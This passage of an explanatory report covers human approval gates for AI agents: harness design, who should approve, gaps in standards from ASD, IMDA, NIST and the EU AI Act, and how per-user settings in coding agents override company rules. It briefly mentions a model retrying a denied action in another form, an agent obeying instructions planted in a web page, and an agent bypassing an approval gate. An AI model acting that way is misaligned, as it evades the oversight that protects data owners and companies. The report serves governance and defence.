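# Human approval before AI agents act: the missing company-wide standard and what approval gates require

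## What is an approval gate, and what happens when an agent reaches one?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act on other systems and carry out a task over several steps. If a customer asks about a late refund, a chatbot writes a reply, while an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and email the customer. Companies now use agents to change records, send messages, move money and deploy software. An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs, regardless of who built or started them.

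An approval gate is a point at which a proposed action cannot run until an authorised person has approved it. The approver is whoever is entitled to approve that action, and may be someone other than the person who started the agent. Companies used approval gates before AI, and many require a second signature on a large payment. With agents, software has to intercept the action after the model proposes it and before it takes effect.

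### From proposal to action

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs to make tool calls and have a harness to handle them. A tool call is a structured request to run one operation, such as a command, a payment or a database change, and it includes the tool's name and the details of the operation. The harness is the software around the model that receives these calls and runs, blocks or pauses them. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness". Much of what a harness does is unrelated to safety, such as managing the agent's memory and retrying failed operations. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) therefore treats guardrails, such as a spending cap or a block on destructive commands, as only one part of it.

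*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the basic cycle, based on Joshi's work building one desktop harness and testing ten others. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions it specifies, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done.

Suppose an analyst at a retail company asks an agent to tidy a database. The agent's first few tool calls only read data, listing the tables, counting rows and looking for duplicates. In the customer table, the agent finds 40,000 rows for people who have not logged in for three years. The model then writes a call to the tool that runs database commands, with a command that would delete all 40,000 rows. The table is in production, so the company's live services depend on it.

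At this point all the rows are still there, because the call is only a few lines of text in the harness's memory. As Joshi writes, the model's reply "is a request, not a decision". The harness now checks the call against a rule, which may sit in the harness itself or in a policy engine. A policy engine is software outside the model that applies written rules to a proposed action and returns allow, deny or ask a person. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a system with exactly these three results, called ALLOW, DENY and REQUIRE_APPROVAL.

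*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) has the software apply prohibitions first and permissions second, then refer any action that neither covers to a person. An action that nobody foresaw therefore goes to a person, whereas a harness that stopped only for a list of known dangers would let it through.

What follows depends on the answer:

- **Allow.** The harness runs the deletion, the database reports that 40,000 rows are gone, and the harness passes this result to the model, which moves on to its next step.
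- **Deny.** The rows stay, and the harness tells the model so. Joshi recommends that the message name the source of the refusal and state that the action did not happen, since a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. Better wording discourages a model from trying the same thing in another form, but cannot prevent it.
- **Ask a person.** The harness holds the call and sends a request to the approver.

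The third case is the most complicated. In the design described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system first saves the whole call: the tool, its parameters, the records it refers to and an assessment of the risk. It then sends a request to the approvers specified in the tool's policy. The agent receives a notice that approval is pending and can do other work in the meantime, such as correcting misspelt city names. If the approver agrees, the system restores the saved call and runs it with the parameters the approver saw. If the approver refuses, the system sends the reason to the agent, which can pass it on to the user.

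AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to set a time limit on approval requests. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or the system should fall back on a safe default. For a deletion, the safe default is surely to leave the rows alone. A gate "fails closed" if it blocks the action when nobody answers or when the harness cannot reach the gate.

The same method works for agents that write a short program instead of making separate tool calls. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the generated code for sensitive tools, including database writes, and pauses before running it. The system can also be set to approve automatically. It still pauses in that case, but the pause is not a gate in the sense used here because no person has consented.

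If the only safeguard is an instruction to ask before deleting anything, the model has to enforce it on itself. It may misread the instruction, or follow a contrary one planted in a web page it reads. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) therefore rejects safety that exists only as an instruction in ordinary language, and gives the harness the power to override the model until a person decides. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype on the same principle in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). The surrounding software intercepts the action, shows it to a person and resumes according to the answer. They ran it 50 times on each of three test applications, with a script that approved every request so that the runs could finish unattended. The runs show that software can reliably stop an agent at a declared point, but they didn't test how well a person would judge the requests.

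### Who can say yes

At least three people could plausibly approve the deletion, and they know different things.

The analyst who started the agent knows the task's purpose. The analyst is also the easiest person to reach, which is why so many products ask the user for approval. But the analyst wants the job finished and may not know which other systems read the customer table. The table's owner, perhaps the head of the customer data team, would know that some of those 40,000 people order by telephone and never log in. A security officer might not know the task's purpose or how those customers order, but might know that the company is legally required to keep certain records, or that an agent elsewhere in the company behaved strangely an hour ago.

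So an approval is only as good as the approver's knowledge and authority. If the analyst approves the deletion, the log will record that a person consented, but the telephone customers will still be gone. A rule that a person must approve deletions is incomplete until it specifies which person. Companies already seem unsure about this. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue, 37% said AI has confused who owns a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

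### How much freedom an agent has

An agent can run an action without asking or ask for approval first, and there is a useful level between the two. These three levels apply to any action that the rules do not forbid outright.

| Level | What happens | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Act freely | The action runs, and only the log shows it | Counting rows, listing duplicates |
| Act and notify | The action runs, and a person hears of it at once | Marking 200 rows as possible duplicates, which one command can reverse |
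| Wait for approval | Nothing runs until the approver agrees | Deleting 40,000 customer rows |

Only the third level is an approval gate. A notice can look similar on the screen because it shows the same person much the same text, but it arrives after the action has run. Harnesses can also narrow an action before letting it through. Luo and Leon-Garcia include an outcome they call "sanitize", in which the software alters the content of a request or limits its parameters. For instance, a harness could limit the deletion to 100 rows.

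One agent can move between the levels within a single task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a rule that the agent stops for a person if any one of three conditions is met: its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Under the second condition, the agent would stop before the deletion however confident it was, provided that somebody had listed deletions as irreversible. Putting every action at the third level would not be cautious, because people pay less attention as they answer many similar requests, a problem known as approval fatigue.

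### Authorisation and approval

Access rights alone do not solve the problem, although a company can prevent an agent from deleting customer records by not giving it the right to do so.

Authorisation, which covers access rights, determines what an agent may ever do, while approval is consent to a specific action now. The analyst's account in the example probably has the right to delete customer rows, because customers sometimes ask the company to erase their data, and those rows are deleted one at a time. Microsoft notes that agents generally operate as the calling user, so the agent has the same right. The database will therefore accept a command to delete 40,000 rows as readily as a command to delete one, because both pass every access check.

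Microsoft concludes that agents expose access problems companies already had, and that the solution is to manage access rights with more discipline. Narrower rights would remove many dangerous actions before anyone had to review them. But someone still has to be able to delete customer rows, and any person or agent with that right can misuse it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They argue that traditional access control governs only the data, and that the other three need control at the moment of action. Approval is the form of this control that involves a person.

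Many approval prompts offer an "always allow" button. Pressing it turns consent to one action into standing permission for a whole class of actions. Joshi found that the class can be as narrow as one exact command or as wide as everything a tool can do. For a tool that runs database commands, the widest permission would cover the deletion.

The other distinction is between approval before an action and review after it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Review lets work continue while a person inspects the results. It suits actions that someone can undo, and it can reveal patterns that no single request would show. However, Okta's *AI agent governance* notes that the action may be complete by the time a person reads the logs. The company could restore the 40,000 rows from last night's backup, if there is one, but it could not recall emails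 that another system had already sent telling those people their accounts had closed.

Review afterwards also depends on a complete log. Shaw crashed a database that was set to confirm each record before writing it safely to disk. Over five runs, the system lost seven decisions it had already reported to the agents' software, and the usual check for tampering found nothing wrong. The number is small and comes from one laptop, but a reviewer working from that log could not have known anything was missing.

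### One agent and a whole fleet

The mechanism is well understood, but companies lack a shared rule for which actions must wait for a person's approval, and in many products each user sets the rule alone.

Companies have no shared rule for when a person must approve an AI's actions, and their practices vary widely. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed businesses and found that 30% let AI handle most tasks and step in only for high-stakes actions, 29% have people approve most actions, 26% approve every action they can feasibly review, and 15% require no approval. This is a vendor's survey, and businesses may have good reasons to differ, but such an even spread suggests that the industry has no common practice.

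Opinion also seems unsettled over time. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents either allowed agents to make certain production changes after automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Part of such a large drop in one month may reflect a change in who answered. In both months, more than half were willing to allow at least some changes to live systems without human approval.

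Two analysts may have the same job, the same agent and the same access to the customer table, but different approval settings. One has set the agent to ask before every write. The other grew tired of the prompts in the first week and pressed "always allow". A deletion that would wait for the first analyst's approval runs immediately for the second, and the table's owner has had no say in either case. Many harnesses have organisation-wide settings, which Zhou and colleagues describe as constraints that individual projects cannot override, but these apply only to agents that run in that harness. The median enterprise runs three platforms for coordinating agents at once, according to *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026).

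A developer with one agent can tolerate all this. The developer is the user, the owner of the files and the security officer, so there is little question about who should approve. The developer is also usually watching, and a mistake mostly damages their own work.

None of that holds for a fleet. Fleet sizes are uncertain because surveys probably differ in what they count as an agent. Salesforce surveyed 1,050 IT leaders and found an average of 12 agents per organisation, half of them working in isolation from the others. Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation* put the average at 28. Both firms sell software for connecting such systems. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that enterprises will soon deploy agents by the thousands. Control has not kept pace. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders,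 only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents.

Many agents in a fleet also run unattended, started by a schedule, another program or another agent. If nobody receives an agent's request for approval, the request waits forever. Joshi proposes that an unattended run should immediately refuse any action that would need a person's approval, a rule he rates as believed but not yet tested. This is reasonable for a developer, who can leave the job until morning. A company would more likely want the request to reach whoever is on duty and has authority over the customer table, so it needs a record of who that is.

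If 300 agents each propose five actions a day that need approval, and each request takes two minutes to read properly, the company needs 50 hours of review a day, which is full-time work for more than six people. The company can't expect its staff to keep up if 300 separate sets of preferences determine which actions need approval.

Harm can also build up across agents without triggering any one agent's approval threshold. If each agent must ask before deleting more than 10,000 rows, five agents working on separate parts of the cleanup could each delete 8,000 and together remove the same 40,000 customers without the table's owner receiving a request.

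## Does any standard say when an agent must stop and ask?

Several standards say when an agent must stop and ask, but only in general terms. Governments, standards bodies and vendors broadly agree that an agent should wait for a person before it does something serious or hard to reverse. None has published a rule that a company could apply to all its agents without first deciding important details itself.

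A complete rule would specify which actions need approval, who may approve them, what happens if nobody answers, what record the company must keep, and whether anyone has to follow the rule. The deletion of 40,000 customer rows is a good test case because a rule that leaves it unresolved would probably leave many other cases unresolved too.

### Which actions need approval

The most specific official list is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It was released on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved. *Careful adoption* recommends human review or approval where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress (data leaving the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical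 records. It is stricter about logs and audit records, saying that a person should review and approve any request to delete them before it is carried out.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why deleting logs should require human approval. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. An approval requirement for log deletions would have stopped the agent from deleting the logs on the insider's request alone, without delaying the patch.

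The customer rows are a harder case because they need approval if they count as "critical records", and the agencies leave that judgement to each organisation. A manager could argue that people who have not logged in for three years are the least critical customers in the table. The network egress item, by contrast, would have people approving almost everything if a company took it literally, because an agent that searches the web or calls an outside service sends data out of the network many times in one task.

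The agencies probably don't intend that. They also tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match. But that classification is the actual rule for when an agent must ask, and each organisation has to write its own. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would leave little to approve. Companies that already let agents move money and deploy software are using them for much riskier work than the agencies advise.

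The agencies are firm that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is needed.

Singapore has a longer list. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

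- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits set by the user**, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. These come on top of the organisation's own limits.

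Permanent deletion is on the list, so deleting the 40,000 rows seems to need approval, though an engineer could argue that last night's backup makes the deletion reversible. IMDA's levels of human involvement don't settle the question either. At one level, the agent needs approval before steps such as writing to a database. At the next, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment "above a predefined amount". Deleting 40,000 rows falls between an ordinary write and deleting a database, and IMDA suggests no payment threshold.

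Two of the framework's case studies show how differently companies can apply the same principles. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. It barred its agent from production deployments and from changes to security or permissions. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can deploy software, and by default asks the user before editing files or running shell commands. Each user or organisation can relax these defaults for lower-risk projects. Both rules may suit the companies that wrote them, but a customer or auditor could not tell from the framework which one to expect.

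Other guidance calls for approval in much the same cases. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends in its 2026 top ten for agents that a person confirm high-impact or destructive actions, such as deleting, transferring or publishing. AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility into the three levels described earlier and reserves approval for high-risk or irreversible actions, but it doesn't name specific ones.

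These bodies agree that an action's impact and reversibility should decide whether an agent must stop and ask. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other's work. The six agencies refer readers to OWASP, and IMDA cites both OWASP and AWS.

### Who approves, and what happens if nobody answers

The guidance is weakest on who should approve an action. The six agencies ask for a human and AWS asks for a reviewer, but neither explains how a company should choose the reviewer for a given action.

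The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that many products use to connect agents to tools, gives the decision to the user. The general principles in its specification call for the user's consent before any tool runs. The detailed section on tools only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. The protocol cannot enforce either recommendation. A tool's maker can label it as destructive, which might help an application decide when to ask, but applications should treat the label as a hint and not rely on it when it comes from an untrusted source.

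Many products use MCP, so its wording may influence more approval prompts than any government document does. But in the database example the user is the analyst, so an application could follow all of MCP's recommendations without the head of the customer data team ever hearing about the deletion.

IMDA pays more attention to whether the approver is competent. It wants reviewers to have the expertise to judge what an agent proposes, and notes that people who build software by describing it to an AI may be unable to review the resulting code. In its case studies, a qualified engineer at Dayos signs off fixes to failed connections between systems, while recruiters and hiring managers at X0PA, a recruitment software company, still make the decisions on shortlisting and final selection. These are choices by individual companies, though. IMDA, AWS and the six agencies don't offer a general rule,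 even one as short as "the owner of the affected data approves".

They give better guidance on what an agent should do when nobody responds. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. It would also refuse a new kind of action for which nobody has set an approval policy, whereas the design framework described earlier would send such an action to a person. IMDA's approach is safer when a company connects its agents to a new tool, because the agents can't do anything consequential with it until somebody has set a policy. However, it will annoy people who expected the tool to work on the first day. A company could easily combine refusal by default with AWS's advice to try a second reviewer first.

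The six agencies want agents to stop and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain situations. This doesn't cover cases where the reviewer is unavailable, such as when they are asleep.

All three recommend keeping records, but of different things. AWS advises companies to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time, so its log would show that the analyst approved the customer deletion. The agencies want comprehensive logs of what agents decide and do, and want agents kept in environments where they cannot write to those logs. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what agents propose and how long they take to respond, because a low rejection rate or a very quick response may mean that they are approving without thinking. These measures might show that the analyst who approved the deletion approves everything agents propose.

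The advice on what an approver should see is less consistent. AWS would show the approver a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and what the agent has done so far. IMDA prefers a short, clear request with extra details such as the level of risk, rather than long logs. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. A company following both would have to decide for itself whether to show the reasoning.

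### American standards for agents are still in preparation

The US body most likely to write a common rule is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its guidance doesn't bind private companies, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and what regulators expect, especially in regulated industries such as finance.

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use to protect their systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents working together. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both as proposed use cases, with no draft of either. The only outline so far is for predictive AI, which forecasts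 or classifies. The October update renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The agent overlays could matter a lot, because the catalogue already contains a control close to an approval gate. Dual authorisation, AC-3(2), requires two people to approve certain privileged commands or other actions, and the catalogue leaves a blank for the organisation to list them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can fill such blanks for a whole class of systems. NIST could therefore name the agent actions that need approval without inventing a new kind of control, though nothing published so far indicates whether it will.

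A second NIST project concerns identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked the public how to tie an agent's identity to that of the human who authorises its actions, and how to ensure "non-repudiation", meaning proof strong enough that nobody can later deny having given an approval. These are the right questions for a company that wants to know who agreed to a deletion, but the paper did not answer them.

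The project plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. Its page is *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre. The page offers a summary of the comments received and an online resource hub, and still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST also began a wider initiative on agent standards early in 2026. According to Pillsbury, its request for information covered human supervision and escalation.

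*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by NIST staff, warns of approval fatigue and acknowledges that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge" of making human approval both usable and secure. It points to practices that the industry is still developing, such as an approved "flight plan", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. A second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October and returned to identity.

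A third document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent acts outside its instructions. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published it in October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. The technical controls under the first practice include limits on access and network connections, and ways to shut an agent down quickly. None of these controls requires a person to approve an action beforehand.

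The document does define a "control incident," which includes significant uninstructed actions that compromise measures meant to ensure human oversight. If an agent bypassed an approval gate without being told to, that would count as an incident, whatever the agent did next.

### What the law requires

Everything described so far is voluntary. Singapore's framework builds on existing guidelines that Conventus Law describes as non-binding. In July 2026 the country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published a more detailed but also non-binding framework for agents in finance, called SAFR ("Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime"). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes it as covering what an agent may do, how to assess its proposed actions before they run, and which records to keep. WongPartnership's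 *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* adds that it addresses when human oversight should begin. SAFR therefore covers most of what an approval rule needs, though only for one industry, and Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Independent auditors can certify companies against it, and customers can require the certificate in a contract. The standard covers processes such as assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and deciding where people should oversee a system, but it doesn't list actions that need approval. One certified company could let its agents delete customer records freely while another required two signatures, provided that each had assessed the risk and followed its own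 procedures.

ISO has been working on guidance on human oversight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

That Act does require human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these do a job listed in the Act's Annex III, such as filtering job applications, scoring people's credit or helping to run critical infrastructure. Others are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants in Europe would generally fall under these rules, but the retail analyst's database agent would not.

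Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
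- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. Amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

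Even then, a company could comply without many approval gates. Article 14 covers what overseers must be able to do, and it allows the measures to vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For some uses, a trained employee who watches a dashboard and can stop the system at any moment might be enough. The system could still take hundreds of actions without approval, and the employee would have to notice a bad one in time, which an approval gate would not require.

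The Act contains one true approval gate. If a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. The two-person check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. EU lawmakers were evidently able to write a precise gate, but they wrote one only for this unusually sensitive use.

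### Where the gap is

| Document | Names the actions? | Says who approves? | If nobody answers? | Requires a record? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, May 2026 | Examples, including deletion of critical records and logs | A human, with no role given | Stop and escalate when uncertain | Logs of decisions and actions | No |
| IMDA, version 1.5, updated June 2026 | Examples of four kinds | Someone with relevant expertise | Refuse the action | Logs, and audits of approvals | No |
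| AWS | Broad categories | A reviewer, with no role given | Second reviewer or safe default | Reviewer, reason and time | No |
| OWASP's top ten for agents, 2026 | Examples, such as deleting or transferring | A human, with no role given | No general rule | Logs of tool use | No |
| Model Context Protocol | Tool calls in general | The user | No rule for approvals | Recommends logs of tool use | Not enforced by the protocol |
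| NIST overlays for agents | No draft | No draft | No draft | No draft | No draft |
| Booth and colleagues, February 2026 | No | Asks how to link agent and human | No | Asks how to prove approval | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | No | The company assigns roles | The company decides | Event logs | By contract or certification |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only for remote biometric identification | Competent people with authority | No general rule | Logs for at least six months | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |

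A company could make a respectable start on its own policy by combining the six agencies' examples, IMDA's refusal by default and AWS's log entries. It would still have to choose the approvers and would run into three further gaps.

First, none of these documents sets a threshold, such as a number of rows, a sum of money or a number of recipients, above which an agent must stop. This is partly sensible, because a payment that is routine for a bank could ruin a small shop, and a single worldwide figure would be wrong for nearly everyone. But a standard could require each company to set a figure, state it in a common format and name the person responsible for it. At present, a company can claim to require approval for "high-impact" actions without defining the term.

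There is also no common format for approvals, though there are formats for controlling access. NIST's August post points to OAuth 2.0, which lets a person or company give software limited access to a service, and to AuthZEN, which gives software a standard way to query an outside policy engine. With these, a system can check whether an agent may delete customer rows. The documents in the table don't define a common message to show that the head of customer data approved this particular deletion, with these details, at 2.05 this afternoon. Two products could therefore follow the published advice and still produce requests and records that a company can't handle together.

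Testing has advanced further, at least in Singapore. IMDA already advises companies to test an agent's controls before deployment by attempting forbidden actions and checking that the controls block them. On 14 October 2026 it announced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). More changes may follow, since CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported a week earlier that the government was reviewing its frameworks for agents.

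Testers have no agreed standard to test against. IMDA, for example, treats a low rejection rate as a possible warning sign, but the same rate could mean that the agent's proposals are good. If a company has left customer deletions off its list of actions that need approval, a tester can confirm that every approval gate on the list works but can't cite a common rule that requires the list to include deletions.

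## Why do settings chosen by each user defeat a company-wide rule?

A company can make its own rule without waiting for a standard. For example, it could require the head of customer data to approve any deletion of more than 1,000 customer rows. But someone would have to turn that rule into settings, and the person using the agent often controls those settings.

### How a user decides when the agent asks

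Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, gives users several ways to make this decision. The broadest is the permission mode, which sets how often the agent stops to ask. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes six:

- **Manual** asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- **acceptEdits** lets the agent edit, move and delete files in its working folder without asking.
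- **plan** has the agent research and propose changes, which normally wait until the user approves the plan.
- **auto** has a second model review actions in place of the user.
- **dontAsk** refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt.
- **bypassPermissions** skips nearly all prompts and safety checks.

Recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode unless the user or the company has chosen another mode. A user can switch between most modes mid-session with a keystroke.

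When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic, this saves an allow-rule in the project's folder, which lets that command run without a prompt in every later session in that project. A similar answer about a file edit lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write ask-rules, which force a prompt, and deny-rules, which block an action.

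A single allow-rule can permit many commands. A rule for `git log *` lets the agent read the project history stored by the program Git, while a rule for `git *` lets it run every Git command, including those that rewrite that history.

### Whose setting wins

A user, a team and an administrator may all have set something different. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives the order for Claude Code, from highest to lowest:

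1. managed settings, which the company deploys
2. options typed when starting the session
3. the user's own file for this project
4. the team's shared file for this project
5. the user's own file for all projects

In Claude Code, the user's settings file for a project outranks the team's. If both files choose a starting mode, the user's choice normally applies. Claude Code merges lists of rules instead. Anthropic explains that each file can add entries to a list but can't remove another file's. Deny rules then override ask rules, which override allow rules, whichever file they came from.

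If a team just leaves database writes off its shared list of allowed actions, any member can still allow them in their own settings. To hold everyone to the same behaviour, the team has to write an ask-rule or a deny-rule for database writes.

OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists four approval policies for Codex, the company's coding agent: "untrusted", "on-failure", "on-request" and "never". OpenAI says Codex looks for settings in the current folder and its parents, then in the user's home folder, then in a folder for the whole machine. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration* (2026) describes two separate files for administrators. One holds requirements that users can't override, and the other holds defaults that users can change during a session but that return at the next launch.

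Codex looks for requirements first in the company's online dashboard, then in Apple's device-management system, then in a file on the machine, and it uses the first match, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup* (2026).

CoCo is an agent made by the data company Snowflake. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes three approval modes, and the user's choice applies to every project on the machine. Administrators can block the mode that skips approvals, and anyone already using it then returns to the default.

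| | Claude Code | Codex | CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can't override | Managed settings | Requirements | Managed settings |
| What users can choose | A mode for each session, project or machine | A policy for each session, project or machine | One mode for the whole machine |
| How an administrator forbids running without approval | Set `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Leave "never" off the list of allowed policies | Use the `permissions.dangerouslyAllowAll` setting |

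An administrator who decides that nobody may switch approvals off has to express that one decision in three ways, which is tedious but possible. Decisions about a particular action raise harder problems.

### One deletion, four employees

Suppose the customer table is in Snowflake and four employees each ask an agent to tidy it. Three of them use Claude Code with the same database tool, and the company has deployed no managed settings.

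- **The analyst** works in Manual mode and has no rule for the database tool. Claude Code shows the proposed deletion of 40,000 rows and waits for the analyst's answer.
- **The engineer** uses dontAsk mode because the agent often works overnight. Claude Code refuses the deletion, and nobody receives a question.
- **The contractor** found the prompts annoying and starts every session in bypass mode. The deletion runs, and the contractor may learn of it from the agent's summary.

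None of the three users has broken a rule. But the company couldn't tell its auditor whether deleting customer rows needs approval, because the answer depends on which user was running the agent.

If all three had kept the default auto mode, the second model would normally have checked the deletion. But an allow-rule takes effect before that model checks anything. Auto mode disables the broadest allow-rules for shell commands, but Anthropic's list of disabled rules doesn't include one for a database tool. So someone who once allowed that tool in order to count rows may also have allowed the deletion.

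The fourth employee, a finance manager, uses Snowflake's agent, CoCo, and pressed "Always allow" last week on a harmless query. In CoCo, approval of a database command covers only the statement the user saw, so the agent asks again before the deletion. The Claude Code user with the allow-rule did roughly the same thing, but that user's agent doesn't ask before the deletion.

The company also can't copy the engineer's setting to CoCo, because none of CoCo's three modes automatically refuses actions that would need a prompt. An overnight job that reaches a prompt stalls, and Snowflake suggests running a new job once by hand to approve the tools it needs. The rows are safe while the job is stalled, but the company would need another way, such as a deny rule, to set the rule that "unattended agents may not delete customers".

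### What users choose

The contractor's choice is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June 2026, but they describe different groups:

| Figure | Whom or what it describes |
|---|---|
| 49.5% had written an allow-rule for shell commands | Active users of the command-line version |
| 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python | Either all active command-line users or only those with an allow-rule, since the wording fits both |
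| 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | Users, with no further definition |
| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions, not people |

Rules that allow an interpreter matter because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. A user who allows every Python command has also allowed a Python script that connects to the database and deletes the customer records. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

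The 43% who had written an allow-rule that permitted practically anything could be a share of all active command-line users or only of those with an allow-rule. In the first case, almost everyone with an allow-rule had written one this broad. In the second, about a quarter of active users had. Either share is large enough to undermine a company rule that relied on approval prompts.

The 25% is harder to interpret. A few people who start many sessions could account for much of it, and some of those sessions probably ran in isolated test environments, where Anthropic recommends using bypass mode.

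Anthropic published the figures to argue for making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to present manual prompts unfavourably. The figures also predate the change of default, which began in August, and cover Claude Code's users in general. Results may be very different at a company with strict managed settings. Still, the share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and people who had turned prompts off were unlikely to turn them back on unasked.

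Permissions also tend to accumulate, because each "always allow" widens what an agent may do and users rarely narrow it again. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) calls this "scope creep" and finds that few products show users how far permissions have grown during a session. CoCo has a command that clears every remembered approval, which Snowflake recommends when handing a machine to someone else, but a company can't assume that anyone will run it.

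### Products disagree about what approval is

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 paused to ask a person for approval but differed on almost everything else. In the table below, Devin, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot are coding agents, ChatGPT Actions connects ChatGPT to outside services, and LangChain and Microsoft Agent Framework are kits for building agents. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach.

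| | How products differed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command (Claude Code); one call to an outside service (ChatGPT Actions); a whole plan, then the finished code (Devin) |
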